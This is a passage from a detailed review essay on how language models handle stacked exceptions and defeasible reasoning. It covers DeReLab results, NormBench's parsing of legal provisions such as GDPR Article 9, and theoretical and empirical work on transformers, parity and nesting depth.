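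Sadhu and colleagues suggest that most models do worse on default reasoning because its updates are more varied, with conflicting experts and misleading distractors. The three larger Gemma models were exceptions, doing better after defeating updates in default reasoning than in inheritance. The variety of updates may be part of the reason, but the missing definition is a good candidate explanation for GPT-5-mini's worse performance. When the correct answer had changed by the end, GPT-5-mini kept its initial answer only 2% of the time, so it was clearly not just repeating "yes". Many of its wrong answers were probably "unknown". Llama-3.1-70B also often answered "unknown" in default reasoning, which Sadhu and colleagues describe as evasion.

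GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B without thinking are better examples of clinging to a conclusion, because they kept their first answer in 43% and 48% of such cases. Counting the "yes" and "unknown" answers after defeating updates would show how much of each model's failure is clinging. It would also help to know how people read the question. DeReLab has no human baseline, but the earlier experiments on reinstatement suggest that people wouldn't match the answer key perfectly either.

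### Recognising a defeater without changing the answer

GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of defeating updates as "weakening" but gave the correct answer about the hypothesis on only 20.3% of the same turns. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. Sadhu and colleagues call this a "know-but-don't-output" pattern and conclude that these models understand the update's effect but fail to revise their answer.

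If the models answered "unknown", however, their two answers are consistent. Someone who believes that Expert B's denial weakens the case and leaves the Zibber's weight open has understood an undercutting defeater. The answers are inconsistent only if the model says an update weakens the case but still answers "yes" when no other support remains.

In the standard order, the model answers the question about the hypothesis before labelling the update's effect, so it could choose a label that fits the answer it has just given. To check this, Sadhu and colleagues asked six of the models about the effect first. Labelling accuracy on defeating updates fell from 97.0% to 26.4% for Gemma-4-31B, from 88.7% to 20.9% for Gemma-4-12B, and from 80.3% to 41.4% for Qwen3-32B without thinking. Only Gemma-4-E4B, which had hardly ever used the labels correctly in the standard order, improved, from 0% to 34.9%.

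Gemma-4-31B had usually just changed its answer from "yes" to "no", so calling the update weakening took little further reasoning. This explanation fits Qwen3-32B less well, because it had answered "no" less than a third of the time. The reversed order also made most models worse at labelling *supporting* updates, with Gemma-4-31B falling from 46.4% to 11.2%. The question about effects may be harder when it comes first, whether the update is supporting or weakening.

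Resistance to defeating updates persisted in the reversed order. The gap between supporting and defeating updates grew from 67 to 82 points for Qwen3-32B, and from about zero to 26 for Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Only Gemma-4-31B's gap narrowed, by less than a point. The six models did not include GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, which had the largest differences between label and answer, so their labels might have depended on the order too.

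### Clinging to the answer, reacting to the wording

In default reasoning, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B were too reluctant to abandon a conclusion. If models generally gave too much weight to the latest exception, they would abandon conclusions too readily, so this result counts against that bias as a general explanation of errors.

However, some models label an update "weakening" even when the hypothesis already had no support. Suppose Expert B has already broken the chain and the model has answered "no". An update then says that the Zibber is an exception to another rule in the same chain. The hypothesis still has no support, so the correct label is "no effect". Llama-3.1-70B labelled 83.9% of such updates "weakening", and Qwen3-32B without thinking 78.6%, compared with 12.5% for GPT-5.1 and 7.1% for GPT-5-mini. Sadhu and colleagues call this semantic override, because the model reacts to negative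 wording even though the logic is unaffected.

These percentages overstate the evidence for a last-exception reading, because they measure the label and not the answer about the hypothesis. The label is also defensible, because a second break in the chain would matter if a more reliable expert later repaired the first. In that sense, the second break weakens the case for the hypothesis.

Inheritance puzzles test more directly whether the latest line sways a model's verdict. When a negative update concerned a neighbouring branch, Llama-3.1-70B wrongly answered "no" only 6.2% of the time and Qwen3-32B only 3.6%, compared with 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On the easy trees, Llama-3.1-8B also switched to a wrong answer after 36.2% of all irrelevant updates. The latest line therefore seems to sway the verdict itself mainly in this small model.

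Qwen3-32B sticks to its answers too often but also responds too strongly to negative wording. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found a similar combination in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Choosing an answer made the models more confident in it, and so less likely to change it. Yet they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answer, compared with advice that agreed with it.

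If a model favours an answer because it has already given it, some of the errors in DeReLab come from the multi-turn format rather than the exceptions. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) reports that performance dropped by an average of 39% across six generation tasks when the same instructions were spread over several turns instead of given all at once. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that keeping a model's earlier replies in the conversation contributes to such losses on maths problems, because mistakes carry over from one turn to the next. Those tasks leave the model guessing about missing details, whereas a DeReLab question has a definite answer at every turn, so the effect in DeReLab could be quite different in size.

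A simple control would be to put the background and all the updates so far into one message and ask only once. If GPT-5.1 then answered "no" after a defeat, its earlier "yes" would be the likely cause of the errors. If it still answered "yes", it would be failing to apply the exception even with no earlier answer in the conversation.

### Extended thinking

Qwen3-32B was the only model tested both with and without extended thinking. In default reasoning, thinking reduced the accuracy gap between supporting and defeating updates from 67 points to 0.8. Accuracy after defeating updates rose from 30.7% to 87.3%, while accuracy after supporting ones fell from 97.6% to 88.1%. The share of cases in which the model wrongly kept its first answer dropped from 48.3% to 3.2%. The model was also less affected by negative wording, labelling 34.9% of the updates that had no effect as weakening, down from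 78.6%. In inheritance, thinking reduced the gap from 30 points to 6.5.

This is strong evidence that Qwen3-32B can apply the exceptions when it has room to work through them. The standard prompts tell the model to output only the answer word, so a model without extended thinking cannot write down which rules apply.

Thinking may not remove the problem in general. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, and its gap in default reasoning was 67 points, although the ambiguity of "unknown" could account for much of that. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that two reasoning configurations are too few to establish a pattern, and that they have not explained why the bias arises.

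Step-by-step reasoning has also made default reasoning worse. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 28 models on 20 problems. One problem was whether, given that adults have driving licences and Mary doesn't, one can defeasibly infer that she isn't an adult. Prompting models to reason step by step lowered accuracy by about 11% on average among those that scored above 75% when they answered directly. The two results are compatible because such a prompt differs from the extended thinking that Qwen3-32B learned in training.

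## NormBench: finding which clause overrides which

In most of the tests so far, every rule is a separate statement and the model only has to work out what follows from the rules. Statutes are harder to read because one sentence may contain a rule, its exception and an exception to that exception. A reader must work out which clause limits which before applying any of them. NormBench (Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests only this step. The model receives a real legal provision, with no case to decide, and must produce a tree that links each exception to the clause it limits.

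Chen and colleagues built NormBench because of a failure they call *silent scope omission*, in which a model applies a general rule and drops a nested exception without any sign that something is missing. The result looks compliant and is right in ordinary cases, but it is wrong in the cases the exception covers.

### A counter-exception in data protection law

NormBench includes 95 provisions from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One article of that law, *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, contains a short stack of the right kind. It prohibits the processing of data about a person's health, along with other sensitive data. The ban does not apply if the person has given explicit consent, except where EU or national law prevents the person from lifting it. (The article has other exceptions parallel to consent, which don't matter here.)

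Consent is an exception at depth 1, and the clause about other laws is a counter-exception at depth 2. Write $H$ for the processing of health data, $C$ for consent and $B$ for a law that stops consent from lifting the ban. NormBench's format requires branches that cannot both apply, so the general rule has to exclude the exception explicitly:

$$\text{ban lifted: } H \wedge C \wedge \neg B, \qquad \text{ban applies: } H \wedge \neg(C \wedge \neg B).$$

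Each condition must also point to a *span*, the exact words in the provision that express it. The table shows the correct reading of the article and three mistakes a model could make.

| Consent | Law blocks lifting | Correct reading | Counter-exception omitted | Counter-exception attached to the ban | Conditions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | ban applies | ban applies | ban applies | ban applies |
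| no | yes | ban applies | ban applies | lifted (wrong) | lifted (wrong) |
| yes | no | lifted | lifted | lifted | applies (wrong) |
| yes | yes | ban applies | lifted (wrong) | lifted (wrong) | ban applies |

Omitting the counter-exception has the same effect as stopping at the first exception. Attaching it to the ban makes it a second exception parallel to consent, so the ban no longer applies wherever a law provides that consent cannot lift it. In the last column, the tree correctly stacks one exception on another but swaps their conditions. It still gives the right answer when both exceptions are triggered.

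A model could make either of the last two mistakes while quoting every clause accurately, so someone who checked only the quotations would find nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues call this an "auditability trap".

### The provisions and their annotation

The dataset has 2,290 items: 1,524 provisions from Chinese law, official English translations of 500 of them, and 266 English texts from US tax law, the GDPR and company terms. The annotators divided the items into 5,543 smaller units, each usually a single rule with its conditions and exceptions.

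A language model drafted the trees, and six annotators with legal training corrected them. The work took about 232 hours, an average of six minutes per item. The model did worse on nested exceptions. In a sample of 200 drafts, the annotators accepted 40% without changing the structure, but only 25% for units with a defeat depth of 2 or more.

A draft can influence the person correcting it. To check for this, annotators worked on 100 items without seeing a draft. Their links between spans matched the released answers with a score of 0.97 out of 1, which is good evidence that the drafts did not distort the answer key and that trained people can do the task.

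Before discussion, two annotators chose exactly the same spans 81.2% of the time and attached the exceptions in the same way 65.9% of the time. After discussion and a final ruling, these figures rose to 92.4% and 86.8%. Agreement on the type of norm, such as a duty or a prohibition, rose from 0.76 to 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The later figures measure how far the annotators converged, so they don't indicate how often two lawyers working alone would agree.

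Some disagreement comes from ambiguity in the law. The annotators marked 198 cases as ambiguous, 120 of them because the text did not settle how two clauses overlap or which has priority. In the main scores, only one answer counts as correct for each case. When Chen and colleagues also accepted the reasonable alternatives, the rate of exactly right shapes on ambiguous cases rose from 0.41 to 0.49.

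The dataset probably has fewer counter-exceptions than its summary suggests. Chen and colleagues place 610 units in a level with one layer of defeaters and 846 in a level described as deep or containing counter-exceptions, which would make at least 1,456 units with an exception. But only 9% of the units, about 500, have the explicit exclusion that the format is supposed to require for every exception. The levels presumably also count other kinds of nesting, such as conditions within conditions.

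### Links fall with depth, shape does not

The main measure of structure is *Edge-F1*, which combines the share of links in the model's tree that are right with the share of the correct tree's links that the model found. A perfect tree scores 1. *Skeleton-EM* is the share of trees whose pattern of attachment exactly matches the correct one. For each measure, Chen and colleagues divide the score at depth 2 or more by the score at depth 0. A ratio below 1 means that the model does worse on deep units.

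| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-F1, depth 0 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Edge-F1, depth 1 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Edge-F1, depth 2 or more | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Edge-F1 ratio | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Skeleton-EM ratio | 1.06 | 2.56 | 2.19 |

Chen and colleagues report that scores stay fairly stable until depth 2, where they clearly drop. This fits only GPT-5.2, which lost 0.04 at the first layer of exceptions and 0.11 at the second. The other two models lost slightly more at the first layer than at the second, so their decline began with ordinary exceptions. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may score higher.

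The ratios for shape suggest that models still identify a stack of exceptions but attach it to the wrong words, as in the last column of the Article 9 table. If so, this failure occurs before the tracking failures described above. A model that puts the wrong condition at one layer will reach wrong verdicts even if it evaluates the chain perfectly. Each extra layer adds a condition the model can misplace, so on a yes-or-no benchmark these errors could look the same as losing track of which rule is in force.

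But the shape ratios are weaker evidence than they look. A rate cannot exceed 1, so Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 2.56 means it matched the shape of at most 39% of the units without exceptions. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the limit is about 46%. Their ratios are high partly because both models did badly on the simplest units. They may have invented exceptions there, or the measure may also cover other parts of the tree. Unfinished answers also lowered the scores.

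Still, a trained parser in the same comparison got worse on deep units, so they are not simply easier to match in shape. Its shape ratio was 0.42, and its Edge-F1 fell from 0.10 at depth 0 to zero at depth 2 or more. A more lenient measure, which counts the edits needed to turn the model's tree into the correct one, also stayed steady for the three language models, with ratios of 1.06 to 1.16. Overall, their deep trees were therefore about as close to the correct ones as their shallow trees were.

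### Wrong words or wrong links

Edge-F1 is low even at depth 0, where there is no exception to attach. It also covers links to conditions and legal effects, so a fall in the score could come from errors in any of the three kinds of link.

Chen and colleagues compare the link score with a score for the spans alone. GPT-5.2 scored 0.42 on spans and 0.22 on links across the main test. They take the gap as evidence that models can find the relevant text but cannot assemble it. But a link counts as correct only if the spans at both ends are correct. A model that got each span right 42% of the time, independently of the others, would get both right only about 18% of the time, even if it made no mistakes in connecting them. This is only a rough check, because the scores are not exactly probabilities. Still, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all scored somewhat higher on links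 than this calculation gives for their span scores.

Much of the low Edge-F1 could therefore come from choosing the wrong words, and so could the decline with depth. On this rough model, if every connection were still right, GPT-5.2's accuracy on each span would have to drop from about 47% to 26% to explain the fall in its Edge-F1 from 0.22 to 0.07. Span scores for each depth would show whether this happened.

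The small number of deep units is another difficulty. We can estimate how many test units contain any exception from the scores of two simple parsers in the main test. The parsers recovered only 1.1% and 2.3% of the exceptions in those units, but scored about 0.84 on a broader measure of recall that covers every unit.

The parsers may have reached 0.84 because units without exceptions count as fully correct. This is simpler than Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the parsers collected anything that looks like an exception, and a parser that did that should also find the real ones. If units without exceptions do count as correct, both pairs of figures imply that 16.4% of the test units contain an exception. The nine language models' completion rates all match whole numbers out of 1,076 units. If that is the size of the test set, about 176 units contain an exception.

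If the depth scores come from the same test, the units at depth 2 or more are only part of those 176. Chen and colleagues give no counts or margins of error for the depth groups. The deepest group also pools all depths from 2 up, so we can't tell whether scores differ between depths 2 and 3. A parity pattern would not be expected anyway, since linking a counter-exception to its exception doesn't require reversing a verdict.

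### How often exceptions go missing

On units that contain exceptions, Claude Opus 4.5 recovered 64% of the exceptions, DeepSeek-V3.2 62%, GPT-5.2 57% and Gemini 3 Pro 55%. Of two models trained for legal work, ChatLaw recovered less than 1% and LawGPT recovered 7%.

Some exceptions were missing because the models returned no usable tree, rather than a tree that silently omitted them. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 77% of the units and GPT-5.2 completed 84%, and the overall recall scores are consistent with scoring unfinished units as zero. If the models failed to finish equally often on units with and without exceptions, Claude recovered about 83% of the exceptions in the units it completed and GPT-5.2 about 68%. Claude would then have silently omitted about one in six of those exceptions and GPT-5.2 about one in three. Those rates are still serious for a system that applies rules automatically,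 but a program can at least detect an unfinished tree and send the provision to a person.

Unfinished trees probably don't explain why Edge-F1 falls with depth. If they were much more common on deep units, the shape scores should have fallen too.

### Depth or length

As with the Arkon cascade, statutes with more levels of exceptions are usually also longer and have more conditions, so the nesting itself may not cause the decline in accuracy.

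Chen and colleagues describe two controls for length. One compares units of different depths but about the same length and, optionally, the same number of branches. The other uses *minimal pairs*, in which a single exception with a clear signal word makes a shallow unit deeper without adding much text. These are the right comparisons, but the paper's account of the depth test gives no figures for either, only scores by depth group, which do not control for length. The conclusion that depth rather than length is the bottleneck is therefore plausible but unsupported by the published numbers.

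Another result in the same paper suggests that the amount of text matters. Models did better when they parsed a provision one unit at a time than when they parsed it whole. This shows that depth is not the only difficulty, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because splitting a provision also leaves fewer clauses where a model could wrongly attach an exception.

*OpenExempt* (2026) gives some independent evidence from US bankruptcy law. It generates legal questions and their solutions, and its benchmark contains 9,765 questions. Across 13 language models, performance dropped sharply only when the reasoning paths were longer or the questions contained obscuring statements. Either could accompany a deeper stack of exceptions in a real statute.

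A designer could make the minimal pairs stricter by adding text to *both* versions. In Article 9, for instance, the designer could replace the clause about other laws with an equally long description of what counts as explicit consent. The article would keep its length and number of conditions, but its depth would fall from 2 to 1. If models linked the description correctly but the counter-exception incorrectly, nesting would be the likely cause.

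### The same law in Chinese and English

The 500 translated provisions allow a test that doesn't depend on the answer key. A provision and its official translation should have the same structure, so a model should draw the same tree for both. Chen and colleagues scored how closely the two trees matched from 0 to 1, ignoring the wording.

| Model | Average | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
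| GPT-5.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Each model did about equally well in Chinese and English, but its trees for the two versions often differed. Claude Opus 4.5's trees, for example, scored 0.65 for similarity to the correct tree in Chinese and 0.66 in English. When Chen and colleagues read some mismatched pairs, they found that translation can obscure where an exception belongs. Sometimes a proviso at the end of a Chinese sentence clearly attaches to the exception before it but becomes an independent condition in English. Some mismatches may therefore come from real differences between the texts, not mistakes by the model.

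Only Claude's agreement fell steadily with depth. The other two models dipped at depth 2 and then recovered, which is probably noise, since Chen and colleagues say deep cases are rare in this set. These results therefore offer little support for their view that nesting drives the disagreement between languages.

They also complicate the claim that models preserve the shape of a stack. The comparison ignores wording, so a model that reliably got the shape right in both languages would produce matching trees. Claude had the highest shape ratio in the depth test but the lowest agreement at depth 3 or more. The two tests used different provisions, and the agreement score may cover more of the tree, but a model that reliably recovered the shape should still have scored higher on agreement.

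### Giving the model the tree

If models go wrong because they misread the structure of a provision, giving them the structure should help. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a tree of the statute to the prompt for tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks in English. These tasks require an answer about a case, unlike the parsing test.

Across all the LegalBench tasks they used, the tree raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 37.8% to 42.0% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 45.7% to 41.1%. They then separately examined cases where the statute contains an exception, and the subset of those cases where the facts trigger the exception.

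| Model | Cases | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | exception in the statute | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| | exception triggered | 25.7% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | exception in the statute | 48.4% | 38.2% |
| | exception triggered | 42.2% | 38.0% |

Without the tree, both models did worse when the exception was triggered, as expected if they sometimes dropped the exception. With the tree, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 6.25 points on those cases. GPT-4o-mini still lost 4.2 points, but that was less than half of its loss on all cases with an exception.

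The tree therefore seems to have hurt both models when an exception was present but *not* triggered. If the overall figure is a simple average, DeepSeek-V3.2's gain of 6.25 points on triggered cases but only half a point overall implies a loss on the other cases, unless fewer than about one in twelve cases were triggered. One possible reason is that a tree makes every exception prominent, so a model may apply one without checking its condition. The tree would then be replacing silent omission with the cruder form of last-exception reading. Counting the wrong answers that rely on an untriggered exception would test this.

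DeepSeek-V3.2's gain also needs some caution, because another DeepSeek model, with help from the tree, decided which cases had a triggered exception. It may have favoured cases where the tree made the exception easy to see, and the tree was most likely to help in those cases. The trees may also have been wrong. NormBench's annotators did not check the trees for LegalBench, and the parsing scores show how unreliable automatic trees are. A loss for GPT-4o-mini could mean that it misused a correct tree or followed an incorrect one.

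On LexEval, a Chinese legal benchmark, the tree made no difference to DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 85.7% with or without it, and raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 48.1% to 49.2%. GPT-4o-mini gained more on the tasks with exceptions, rising from 38.9% to 50.0%. Asking the models to work through the exceptions step by step did not reliably improve accuracy on either benchmark, with or without the tree.

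In all these experiments, the model still has to evaluate the tree. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026) leaves that to an ordinary program. A language model translates a legal text into a graph once, and the program then applies the graph to every case. Compared with models that reason afresh each time, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, this method gave almost perfectly consistent results and cut computing costs by over 90% for large numbers of cases. It removes tracking failures during evaluation, but it cannot correct a mistake in the graph. If the language model attached Article 9's counter-exception to the ban instead of to consent, the program would wrongly lift the ban whenever a law prevents consent from lifting it.

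## Nested logic and parity in transformers

A model that receives a correct tree of clauses still has to evaluate it. This takes only Boolean logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". On the museum's four-line board, one formula decides whether a visitor pays:

$$v_0 = t_0 \wedge \neg\,(t_1 \wedge \neg\,(t_2 \wedge \neg\, t_3)).$$

Each exception adds a "not" inside the previous one, so a stack of exceptions can be written as a logical formula. If models make as many mistakes on these formulas in bare symbols as they do on the board, nested logic in general causes their decline in accuracy. If they make more mistakes on the board, the extra ones come from reading the exceptions.

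### When a chain of exceptions is a parity problem

The sentence "it is false that it is true that it is false that visitors pay" means that visitors pay, because "false" occurs an even number of times. Computer scientists call the general problem PARITY, which is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so a correct procedure must read every digit.

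A chain of $n$ triggered defeaters corresponds to a string of $n$ 1s, because adding or removing one layer reverses the verdict.

An untriggered defeater, however, cuts off everything above it, whereas a 0 passes the result along unchanged. For the girl of 15 who comes with a tour group in January, changing her age or the month would reverse the verdict, but she would still get in free if she came alone.

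An ordered chain is therefore easier than PARITY. Without counting, a reader can find the first untriggered defeater and check whether its number is odd or even. If the lines are shuffled, the reader must also follow the references from one line to the next.

Parallel exceptions can make the problem harder than PARITY. A triggered rule is in force when none of its exceptions are in force, which is the logical operation "nor". Any Boolean formula can be rewritten using only "nor", so evaluating a branching tree of exceptions is in general as hard as evaluating Boolean formulas.

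### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process all input tokens in parallel through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between positions. The number of layers doesn't grow with the input, which limits how many dependent steps the network can take before it produces its next token.

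Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied whether transformers can compute PARITY, which is whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is even or odd. His strongest result assumes *hard* attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. For any such transformer, one can fix a small share of the digits in a long input so that the heads attend to those positions. The output then depends on at most $c$ of the remaining digits, where $c$ does not grow with the input's length. Changing any of the other unfixed digits reverses the correct answer but not the output, so the transformer must get some inputs wrong.

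This proof does not cover the ordered chain of exceptions. One hard-attention head can search for untriggered defeaters, and Hahn's tie-breaking rule makes it select the first one. The verdict then follows from information about that position.

Real transformers use *soft* attention, a weighted average over positions. For these, Hahn shows that changing one symbol in an input of length $n$ changes the final internal state by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$. So on long inputs, the network can't confidently give opposite answers to two strings that differ in one digit. It can still answer both correctly, because a tiny difference in the right direction is enough. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer that solves PARITY perfectly. They also used layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step, to make its answers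 as confident as desired.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if the precision of its internal numbers grows no more than logarithmically with the length of the input. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are true. PARITY is in TC⁰, so this result doesn't rule out a transformer computing it. Evaluating arbitrary Boolean formulas is probably outside TC⁰, although nobody has proved this. If it is, no transformer of this kind can evaluate every tree of exceptions in a single pass.

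### Written steps and short chains

Writing down intermediate results changes the limit, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. For a chain of exceptions, the model could state whether each line is in force, starting from the top. Each step requires only the previous result and one trigger.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that transformers can recognise all *regular languages*, a class of problems that includes PARITY and needs only a fixed amount of memory, if the number of steps they write out grows in proportion to the input's length. They gain little if it grows only logarithmically. With polynomially many steps, they can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, according to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*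 (2026) reports that they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if the number of steps is unbounded. All these results concern what transformers could compute with suitable weights, not what they learn in training.

None of the limits explains a failure at three or four levels of exceptions, because they apply only to sufficiently long inputs. Hahn points out that for any maximum length, one can build a transformer that solves PARITY perfectly up to that length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate that a transformer with 32 layers, the number in some models with 7 billion parameters, is deep enough to recognise any regular language on strings of up to 107 symbols. With 80 layers, the maximum length rises to about 440,000 symbols.

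A symbol in this construction is not equivalent to a sentence on a museum board, and a model also needs some of its layers to process the prose. But four defeaters are far fewer than 107 symbols, so if a large model fails on them, the likely causes are what it learned and how it interpreted the text, rather than its number of layers.

### Nested formulas without exceptions

Several experiments show accuracy falling as nesting deepens, even without exceptions. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2025) trained small GPT-2 models to evaluate formulas with at most five operations, then varied the number of operations (length) separately from the number of nested levels (depth). The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers; guessing would score 50%.

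| Depth | Length 5 | Length 6 | Length 7 | Length 10 | Length 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 86 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| 5 | 98 | 82 | 57 | 62 | 56 |
| 6 | – | 64 | 54 | 54 | 58 |
| 7 | – | – | 48 | 51 | 52 |

He reports an average correlation with accuracy of −0.92 for depth and −0.21 for length, and concludes that depth is by far the greater difficulty. But the length correlations leave out length 5, the only length in the table that the models had trained on. At depth 5, accuracy drops from 98% to 57% when only two operations are added, and then levels off. When length 5 is included, the correlation between length and accuracy, calculated from the printed accuracies, changes from −0.31 to about −0.60 at depth 4 and from −0.18 to about −0.50 at depth 5. Accuracy in this experiment therefore depends both on depth and on whether the length is within the range seen in training.

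He argues that each layer of the network can resolve only one level of nesting. Yet the accuracy of models with four and eight layers never differed by more than one percentage point at any nesting depth. If the number of layers were the limit, the eight-layer models should have done better.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tests models on plans that all have 48 subgoals and 194 tokens, regardless of nesting depth. The model must give the right type at each closing bracket. In models with 2 to 12 layers, the nesting depth they could handle in one pass depended on the depth of the training plans, not on the number of layers. The task contains no negation, so reversing verdicts cannot explain why deep nesting is hard here.

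A transformer can handle very long inputs and still fail on shallow nesting. In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026), a small transformer was always right on flat inputs of length 1,000 and always wrong on "((id))", which has two levels of brackets. It had been trained only on depths 0 and 1. Training on deeper nesting let it handle nesting up to depth 7, but it then lost its ability to handle long inputs.

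These results suggest that a decline with depth is not specific to exceptions, and that much of it comes from training on shallow examples. The same could be true of large language models if stacked exceptions are rare in their training text. But those models were also trained on a lot of deeply nested computer code, so they may not fail at the same depths as these small networks.

In *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers*, general-purpose language models struggled with highly nested propositional formulas, even with fine-tuning, long written reasoning or instructions to check their own work. Small errors carried through the nested steps and led to wrong answers, as one would expect from a tracking failure. Specialised models trained from scratch showed only mild signs of extrapolating to new depths, and did not learn compact shortcuts that would have solved the task perfectly.

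In a formula, though, an error often doesn't affect the final result. If one input to an "or" is true, the result is true even if the model got the other input wrong. When the other input is equally likely to be true or false, an "and" or an "or" cancels an error half the time, so the chance that the error still affects the result after $k$ such operations is $1/2^k$. In a fully triggered chain of exceptions, only a second error can cancel the first. With the same error rate per step, accuracy should therefore fall faster with depth on these chains than on formulas that mix "and", "or" and "not".

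A model may also skip a level. *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) found that when a transformer mistranslated sentences with an unfamiliar depth of recursion, it had usually left out one of the repeated structures. Such a translation is still mostly right, but when every exception in a chain applies, skipping one level reverses the verdict. If a model did this at every depth, its accuracy would stay low instead of zigzagging.

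Perfect scores on nested negation can also be misleading. In *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, Bao and Fu (2026) trained three small models, BERT, TinyLlama and Qwen2-1.5B, on chains of rules. All three stayed at 100% accuracy when the rules were rewritten with double negations. When the rewrite combined two to five logical laws, Qwen2-1.5B fell to 64.5%, while the other two stayed above 99%.

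The other tests suggest that the models were barely using the rules. Accuracy was between 25% and 29.5% when an essential rule was removed, and zero when a contradictory fact was added. A model that had memorized the original answers and repeated them regardless of the rules would have similar scores. It would also score 100% on double negation, because that rewrite doesn't change the correct answers.

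### A learned shortcut for parity

Some transformers do learn to compute parity. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to follow sequences of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and give the resulting order. A chain of reversing exceptions is the same problem with two objects, because each exception swaps "stands" and "falls".

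Li and colleagues found no evidence that the models followed the rearrangements one at a time, although they could have in principle. Some models used what the researchers call an *associative* algorithm, which combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for 100 rearrangements.

Other models first used parity to halve the number of possible orders. Every rearrangement takes either an odd or an even number of swaps. Counting the odd rearrangements in a sequence shows whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. Knowing this leaves three of the six possible orders of three objects, or 60 of the 120 orders of five. The models then found the exact order with a process resembling the associative algorithm.

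Li and colleagues support the two mechanisms with several kinds of evidence, including probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from each layer's internal state. In the models with the shortcut, probes could read the parity of the final order from early layers, well before they could read the order itself. In the other models, probes could not read the parity before the last layer, if at all.

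Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they find in it. To test this, the researchers changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then copied parts of the internal state from the original run into the new one. In the associative models, they had to copy more of the sequence at each successive layer to recover the original answer, as expected if the models combined rearrangements in pairs. In the models with the shortcut, copying part of the sequence at middle layers recovered everything about the original answer except its parity, so these models evidently handled parity separately.

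Both mechanisms worked almost perfectly up to roughly the training length and then broke down, though the associative models generally performed better on longer sequences. In the models with the shortcut, parity stayed accurate on longer sequences than the full order did. These models also had attention heads that focused on odd rearrangements, and they learned parity before the full order. Li and colleagues could induce the shortcut by first training a model on parity alone.

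With two objects, parity is the whole answer, so a model that counts reversals solves every fully triggered chain of exceptions. But if it counts every triggered exception, including those above a gap, it is using the counting shortcut described earlier, which fails on patterns such as 010 and 101. In the experiment, small transformers learned to count reversals in parallel. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms to follow situations described in ordinary language.

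### Step-by-step answers at greater depths

In *When Reasoning Collapses*, Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues (2026) report the opposite of the theoretical expectation that writing out the steps should help most on deep problems. They asked five models for either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning on two benchmarks, CLUTRR (working out family relationships) and ProofWriter (deciding what follows from facts and rules), and measured depth in reasoning hops.

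On ProofWriter, GPT-5's direct answers were 60%, 80%, 90% and 80% correct at depths 2 to 5. With step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 20%, 10%, 0% and 0%. On CLUTRR, reasoning improved GPT-5's score by 10 points at depth 2, but not at greater depths.

This is weak evidence that reasoning does harm. Each dataset had only 100 items, about 20 at each of five depths, and the direct scores didn't fall steadily with depth. DeepSeek-32B and GLM-4.5-Air scored 0% on ProofWriter at every depth shown, with both kinds of prompt, though even guessing should produce some correct answers on a task with so few possible labels. The scoring reduced each reply to a single label, so it may have failed to find the answer in some replies, especially long ones. In DeFAb, too, most failures came from unusable answers rather than wrong logic. Reading the GPT-5 replies that scored zero would show whether its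 reasoning was at fault.

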